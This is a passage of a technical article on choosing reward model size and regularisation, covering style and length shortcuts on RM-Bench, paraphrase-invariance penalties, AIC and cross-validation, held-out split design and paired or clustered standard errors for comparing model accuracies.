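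All the prompts came from UltraFeedback, so the harder test does not measure accuracy on prompts from a new source. Most of the drop in accuracy came from the new responses. The standard 3B Llama model was 84.0% accurate when only the prompts were changed and 81.0% accurate when only the responses were changed.

Hong and colleagues also tried normalising the scores, which removes their size from training altogether. The resulting model did worse than the standard one in every test, so the size evidently carries useful information.

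Their results on RM-Bench are more informative about shortcuts. On its hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style. On normal pairs the styles match, and on easy pairs the better response has the more elaborate style. These are the results for reward models with 8 billion parameters:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
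| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy where style is misleading and lowered it where style helps, as we would expect if the model relied less on style. Shrinking every score by the same factor would have left all these accuracies unchanged, because no pair would change order. If we assume that the gap in substance is normally distributed across pairs and that style adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the influence of style fell by about 39%, while the average gap in substance, relative to its spread, fell by about 7%.

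The penalty therefore seems to weaken this shortcut more than it weakens the useful signal. Overall accuracy is flat because RM-Bench weights the three kinds of pair equally. The model with $\lambda=0$ is another team's published version, but accuracy also rises on hard pairs and falls on easy pairs across the three models that Hong and colleagues trained themselves. Nothing in the formula suggests that the effect of style would shrink most, so the same might not happen with another shortcut.

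A policy trained against the reward model with $\lambda=0.001$ wrote responses 39% shorter than one trained against the standard model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 9.0%, compared with 8.4% for the standard model's policy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A penalty based on the number of directions in use might have favoured the wrong model. Hong and colleagues measured the effective rank of the backbone's vectors, which is roughly how many directions they spread across. On training data it was 23 for the standard model and 33 for the regularised one, so the regularised model looks more complex by this measure. On RM-Bench both were at about 34, so the standard model had compressed its training data into fewer directions than it used on the benchmark.

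Centring takes very little computation, but it doesn't always seem worth using. *BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for text and images, tested a related penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two scores, and also tested dividing scores by the logarithm of the response's length. The length adjustment brought no improvement on its own, and the final model uses neither method.

### Keeping the ability to predict text

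Fine-tuning on comparisons can also damage features that the backbone learned in pretraining but that the comparisons rarely need. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Yang and colleagues that trains the reward model to keep predicting text at the same time. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$L_{\text{preference}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the chosen response. The reward head and the text-prediction layer share a backbone, so the backbone's vectors have to remain useful for both tasks. The score still comes from the reward head, unlike in an implicit reward model.

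The added text-prediction term preserves features but does not control which ones the reward head uses. Predicting text requires information about style and length as well as meaning, so the features that allow shortcuts are preserved too. The method could still help on new prompts if fine-tuning would otherwise have erased a better cue. It does not help when the backbone is frozen, because no features can then be lost. The extra computation is modest, since the text-prediction layer accounts for less than a tenth of the work in an 8-billion-parameter model.

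### Penalising changes that should not matter

A penalty can target a shortcut more reliably if it uses information that the comparisons lack. *reWordBench* (2025) does this by training reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases. For a linear head, one way to write such a penalty is

$$\tau\,\mathbb E\big[(w^{\top}\delta)^2\big]$$

where $\delta$ is the change in a response's features when someone paraphrases it. An ordinary penalty on $\lVert w\rVert^2$ shrinks the weights in every direction. This one shrinks them only in directions that paraphrasing changes.

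Suppose the paraphrases in the two-cue example vary in length but not in quality. A strong penalty then removes the length weight and leaves the quality weight unchanged. If the paraphrases are all as long as the originals, $\delta$ is zero for length and the shortcut remains. The method therefore requires someone to know which changes should not affect the score and produce examples of them.

In *reWordBench*, the training roughly halved the drop in accuracy that altered inputs caused on one difficult part of RewardBench. It also helped with kinds of alteration other than paraphrasing, the only kind used in training. Policies trained with these reward models produced better responses than those trained with a standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. Training needs at least one paraphrase for each response it covers, and scoring these takes extra computation, but the finished model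 is no slower to use.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* also aims to reduce reliance on length and stylistic cues. Miao and colleagues object that methods aimed only at length leave in other irrelevant information. A general penalty covers more cues, but it relies on the training labels to determine which are relevant, and in the two-cue example those labels favour length.

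The same difficulty arises in choosing the strength of a targeted penalty. Go and colleagues set their penalty by cross-validation on the training comparisons. That method would set a penalty on the length weight to zero, because removing the weight makes predictions worse on the training source.

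## Choosing size with held-out prompts

A developer can measure performance on new comparisons, rather than estimate it with a formula, by training reward models of several sizes and scoring each on comparisons left out of training. This works for any architecture and doesn't require a parameter count. But the result depends on which comparisons the developer leaves out, and the differences between sizes are often too small for an ordinary test set to detect.

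### What AIC saves

Leave-one-out validation removes one comparison, trains on the rest, records the log-probability the model gives the missing label, and repeats this for every comparison. Stone (1977), in *An Asymptotic Equivalence of Choice of Model by Cross-Validation and Akaike's Criterion*, showed that with enough data the sum of these log-probabilities is close to the maximised log-likelihood minus the number of parameters. Multiplying that difference by −2 gives AIC.

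The one-parameter length model from earlier shows how close the two can be. Annotators picked the longer response in 65 of 100 comparisons. Leaving out one of those 65 changes the estimate to 64/99, and leaving out one of the other 35 changes it to 65/99. The leave-one-out total is therefore

$$65\ln\tfrac{64}{99}+35\ln\tfrac{34}{99}=-65.76$$

The ordinary fit scores −64.74, which is 1.02 nats better. AIC's correction for one parameter is 1 nat.

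Removing comparison $i$ moves the fitted parameters by about $-J^{-1}g_i/n$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of that comparison's log-probability. This lowers the log-probability of that comparison's label by about $g_i^{\top}J^{-1}g_i/n$. The sum of these drops over all comparisons is $\operatorname{tr}(IJ^{-1})$, the same penalty as in TIC, which equals $k$ if the model is correct.

With 10,000 comparisons, AIC therefore replaces 10,000 training runs with one. Stone's argument assumes that the comparisons are a random sample, that the model is correct, that the likelihood has a single maximum, and that the curvature matrix has an inverse. Fine-tuned language models violate at least the last two assumptions. WAIC requires neither of those, but *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) notes that WAIC matches leave-one-out validation only if the data are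 independent or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

For a large reward model, a developer would hold out a fixed share of the comparisons or use five-fold cross-validation, which divides them into five parts and holds out each in turn. With five folds, each model trains on 80% of the data. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection*, training on a share $\lambda$ of the data in linear regression is equivalent to multiplying AIC's penalty by $(1+\lambda)/(2\lambda)$. This factor is 1.125 for an 80% share and 1.5 for half, so validation favours small models slightly more than AIC does.

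For reward models, holding out a fifth of the data may instead bias the choice towards larger models. Shen and colleagues found that larger models gained less from each doubling of the training data, so the smaller training set should hurt small models more. On SafeRLHF, the gain per doubling ranged from 2.4 to 4.7 points across their models. Going from four-fifths of the data to all of it is about a third of a doubling, so the gap between two sizes could shift by up to 0.7 points.

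### What each split estimates

The simplest split holds out comparisons at random, but this puts the same prompts in both the training and held-out sets. If annotators rank nine responses to a prompt, holding out a random fifth of the 36 comparisons leaves about 29 in training. A model that has learned that people prefer response A to B and B to C hardly needs to generalise to predict that they prefer A to C. A larger model may benefit more from this overlap because it can memorise more about individual responses.

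Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure one patient repeatedly. In *Fast leave-one-cluster-out cross-validation using clustered Network Information Criterion (NICc)*, Qiu, Lake and colleagues (2024) predicted deaths in neonatal intensive care from daily records of 2,964 infants, with about 22 records each. AIC, which approximates leaving out one record at a time, favoured larger models than validation that held out whole infants did.

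Holding out whole prompts prevents leakage between the training and held-out sets. All comparisons for a prompt and its near-duplicates go on the same side of the split. In the benchmark by Zhou and Li, for example, the 12 prompts written for one task share four responses, so all 12 belong on the same side. Accuracy on the held-out prompts then estimates accuracy on new prompts from the same source.

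A developer can hold out labellers in the same way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, divided its labellers into five groups and trained 6-billion-parameter reward models on four groups at a time. The models' accuracy in predicting preferences differed by less than 3 percentage points between the held-out labellers and those in the training groups. All the labellers came from the same pool, so this is little evidence of how well the models would predict the preferences of other kinds of people.

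The developer has to hold out whole domains, such as all medical questions, to estimate accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The estimate's reliability depends on how closely the held-out domains resemble those that come up in use.

If the training source contains every kind of prompt but in the wrong proportions, importance-weighted validation can correct the mix. It multiplies each held-out loss by the density ratio $r(x)$ that Shimodaira's criterion also uses:

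$$\hat R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r(x_j)\,\mathrm{loss}(x_j,\ell_j)$$

*Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation* (Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller, 2007) proves that leave-one-out importance-weighted cross-validation is almost unbiased for any loss, model or training method. Unlike Shimodaira's criterion, it therefore covers fine-tuned language models. The proof assumes covariate shift and a known, finite density ratio.

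In one experiment, they fitted straight lines to 150 noisy points from a curve and tested them on inputs further along it. They used validation to decide how strongly to weight the training points. The average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted cross-validation, close to the 0.069 from the best choice in hindsight. Estimating the density ratio from data made the error only slightly larger, but the ratio is much easier to estimate with one input variable than with text. Kimura and Hino also cite experiments from 2016 in which estimates of this kind consistently understated the true error.

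An invented example shows how the choice of split can change the result. As in the earlier example, 80% of the training prompts are about coding and 20% are medical, but the shares are reversed in use. On new prompts, the 1B model is right 70% of the time for both kinds. The 3B model scores 75% on coding and 68% on medical, and the 8B model scores 73% on coding and 72% on medical.

| Held-out comparisons | 1B | 3B | 8B | Choice |
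|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random comparisons | 71.0% | 76.6% | 80.8% | 8B |
| Whole prompts | 70.0% | 73.6% | 72.8% | 3B |
| Whole prompts, weighted to match use | 70.0% | 69.4% | 72.2% | 8B |
| All medical prompts, with none in training | 66.0% | 62.0% | 64.0% | 1B |

The developer would choose the 8B model under the random split because of leaked prompts, and under the weighted split because it handles medical prompts best. The last row would matter if the developer expected kinds of prompts that the training data lacked. In published results the larger model usually does better on new data, so in practice different splits should lead to different choices less often than in this table.

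### How large a gap has to be

Suppose two reward models judge the same 1,000 independent comparisons, and on 15% of them one model is right and the other is wrong. Score each comparison +1 if only the larger model is right, −1 if only the smaller one is, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the difference in accuracy. If the difference is small, its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{1{,}000}}\approx 0.012$$

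or 1.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 2.4 points either way, so a smaller gap settles little. If the larger model wins 85 of the 150 disagreements and the smaller one wins 65, the gap is 2.0 points and the interval runs from −0.4 to 4.4.

This paired calculation uses the fact that both models judged the same comparisons. If each model is about 75% accurate and the developer treats the two accuracies as unrelated, the standard error is 1.9 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired calculation wherever possible because it reduces noise without extra data. In this example, pairing reduces the standard error as much as collecting 2.5 times as many comparisons would.

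Detecting small gains still takes many labels. The developer would need about 11,800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of one point. In WebGPT, doubling the size of the reward model added roughly 0.4 points, and detecting a gain that small would take about 73,500 comparisons at the same rate of disagreement.

If several comparisons share a prompt, the interval is wider. Miller's formula for this case adds up the scores within each prompt before squaring them:

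$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the score for comparison $i$, $\bar d$ is the average score and $c$ runs over prompts. Suppose the 1,000 comparisons come from 250 prompts with four each. If scores under the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 1.2 to 1.7 points. If they always match, it is 2.4 points, and even a gap of 4 points could be chance.

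Miller found that allowing for groups of related questions multiplied the standard error of a single model's score by 1.10 to 3.05 on three language-model tests. The largest increase was on a reading test with many questions per passage. The increase may be smaller for a difference between two models, since some passages are hard for both. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The paper's own method resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does paired and clustered comparisons automatically.

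Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. With weights of 0.25 for coding and 4 for medical comparisons, the standard error for 1,000 independent comparisons rises to 2.2 points. Labelling about 300 comparisons from actual use would give the same precision, and the developer wouldn't have to estimate any weights.

For held-out domains, the number of domains matters more than the number of comparisons. If the larger model is better by 3, 2, 4 and 1 points on four domains and worse by 3 on a fifth, its average gain is 1.4 points, but a 95% interval for the average gain across domains in general runs from about −2 to 4.8. Labelling more comparisons in the same five domains would hardly narrow that interval.

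Judges that write out their reasoning add another source of noise because their verdicts can vary between runs on the same input. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) measured this noise separately and found that averaging repeated answers, along with pairing, can reveal much smaller differences. Repeating the test doesn't help with a conventional reward model, which gives the same score every time, but retraining it with another random seed does, because the standard errors above don't include variation between training runs.

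### A procedure for comparing sizes

Before training, the developer should divide the prompts into training, tuning and final test sets. The test set should include at least a few domains that appear in neither of the others. The candidate models should come from one backbone family and train on the same comparisons. Each size should get the same amount of tuning, such as five learning rates, because otherwise the result may reflect differences in tuning effort.

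The stopping time needs tuning separately for each model size. If every model trains for three epochs but the largest performed best after one, its overfitting will seem to be caused by its size. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) handled this by evaluating each model at the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. Tracking log loss on the tuning prompts would also reveal growing overconfidence.

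The final test has to use different prompts from those used for tuning. If ten equally good candidates have measured accuracies that vary independently by about one point, the best will look 1.5 points better than it is. Every model size must also be evaluated on the same test set. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* reports that its 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 64.8%, while the published figures for the original model of that size ranged from 57.4% to 67.5%. Differences between test sets can easily exceed the effect of doubling a model's size.

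The developer should report accuracy separately for familiar prompts and for each new domain. If accuracy rose 2 points on familiar prompts and fell 2 points on a new domain, the changes would cancel out in an average and hide the reversal the developer is looking for.

If two or three sizes remain close, the last step is to train a policy against each, because test accuracy only partly predicts how useful a reward model is in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a correlation of about 0.6 between accuracy on pairs of responses and policy regret, the quality a policy loses by training against the reward model instead of the true reward. Metrics that used five responses per prompt had higher correlations, though this may be partly because they used more responses in total. For estimating accuracy on new prompts, however, a fixed labelling budget is usually better spent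 on more prompts than on more responses to each.

A developer who cannot do several policy runs can at least make the held-out test more like them by including responses sampled from the policy. For a similar reason, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* defines accuracy on the policy's own training prompts instead of on a general benchmark. In the policy runs, developers should train the same starting policy with each shortlisted reward model and have people compare the results at several stages of training, since the best reward model can depend on how strongly the policy is optimised.

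### Where a criterion still helps

Information criteria remain useful when a developer has many small models to compare. Building a linear head from 30 named features, adding the best remaining one at each step, takes 465 fits. Comparing the resulting models by AIC requires no more fits, while ten-fold cross-validation would take another 4,650.

If several comparisons share a prompt, the criterion that Qiu and colleagues propose is a better choice than AIC:

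$$\mathrm{NICc}=-2\ln L+2\operatorname{tr}\big(J^{-1}K_c\big)$$

Here $J$ is the curvature summed over all comparisons. To compute $K_c$, the developer adds up the gradients within each prompt, takes the outer product of each total with itself, and sums these over prompts. If someone accidentally includes every comparison twice, the penalty doubles along with the fit, so the mistake doesn't favour larger models as it does under AIC. In simulations with strongly clustered data, NICc chose almost the same model size as validation that left out whole clusters. In the neonatal data, it selected the same first nine variables in the same order as cross-validation by infant. NICc still needs the inverse of $J$, so it suits small heads but not fine-tuned backbones.

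A criterion can also help choose the number of annotator groups. Suppose a model divides annotators into $G$ groups, each with its own weights on 14 features. It has $14G$ weights and $G-1$ group shares, so a third group adds 15 parameters however many annotators there are. With 10,000 comparisons from 500 annotators, the extra group has to lower $-2\ln L$ by 30 under AIC and by 138 under BIC, or by 93 if BIC counts annotators instead of comparisons. These thresholds are approximate because a model with too many groups is singular, meaning that an unnecessary group can have the same weights as another or a share of zero without changing any prediction. The developer can check the choice by holding out all the comparisons from some annotators and testing whether the extra group improves predictions of their judgments.
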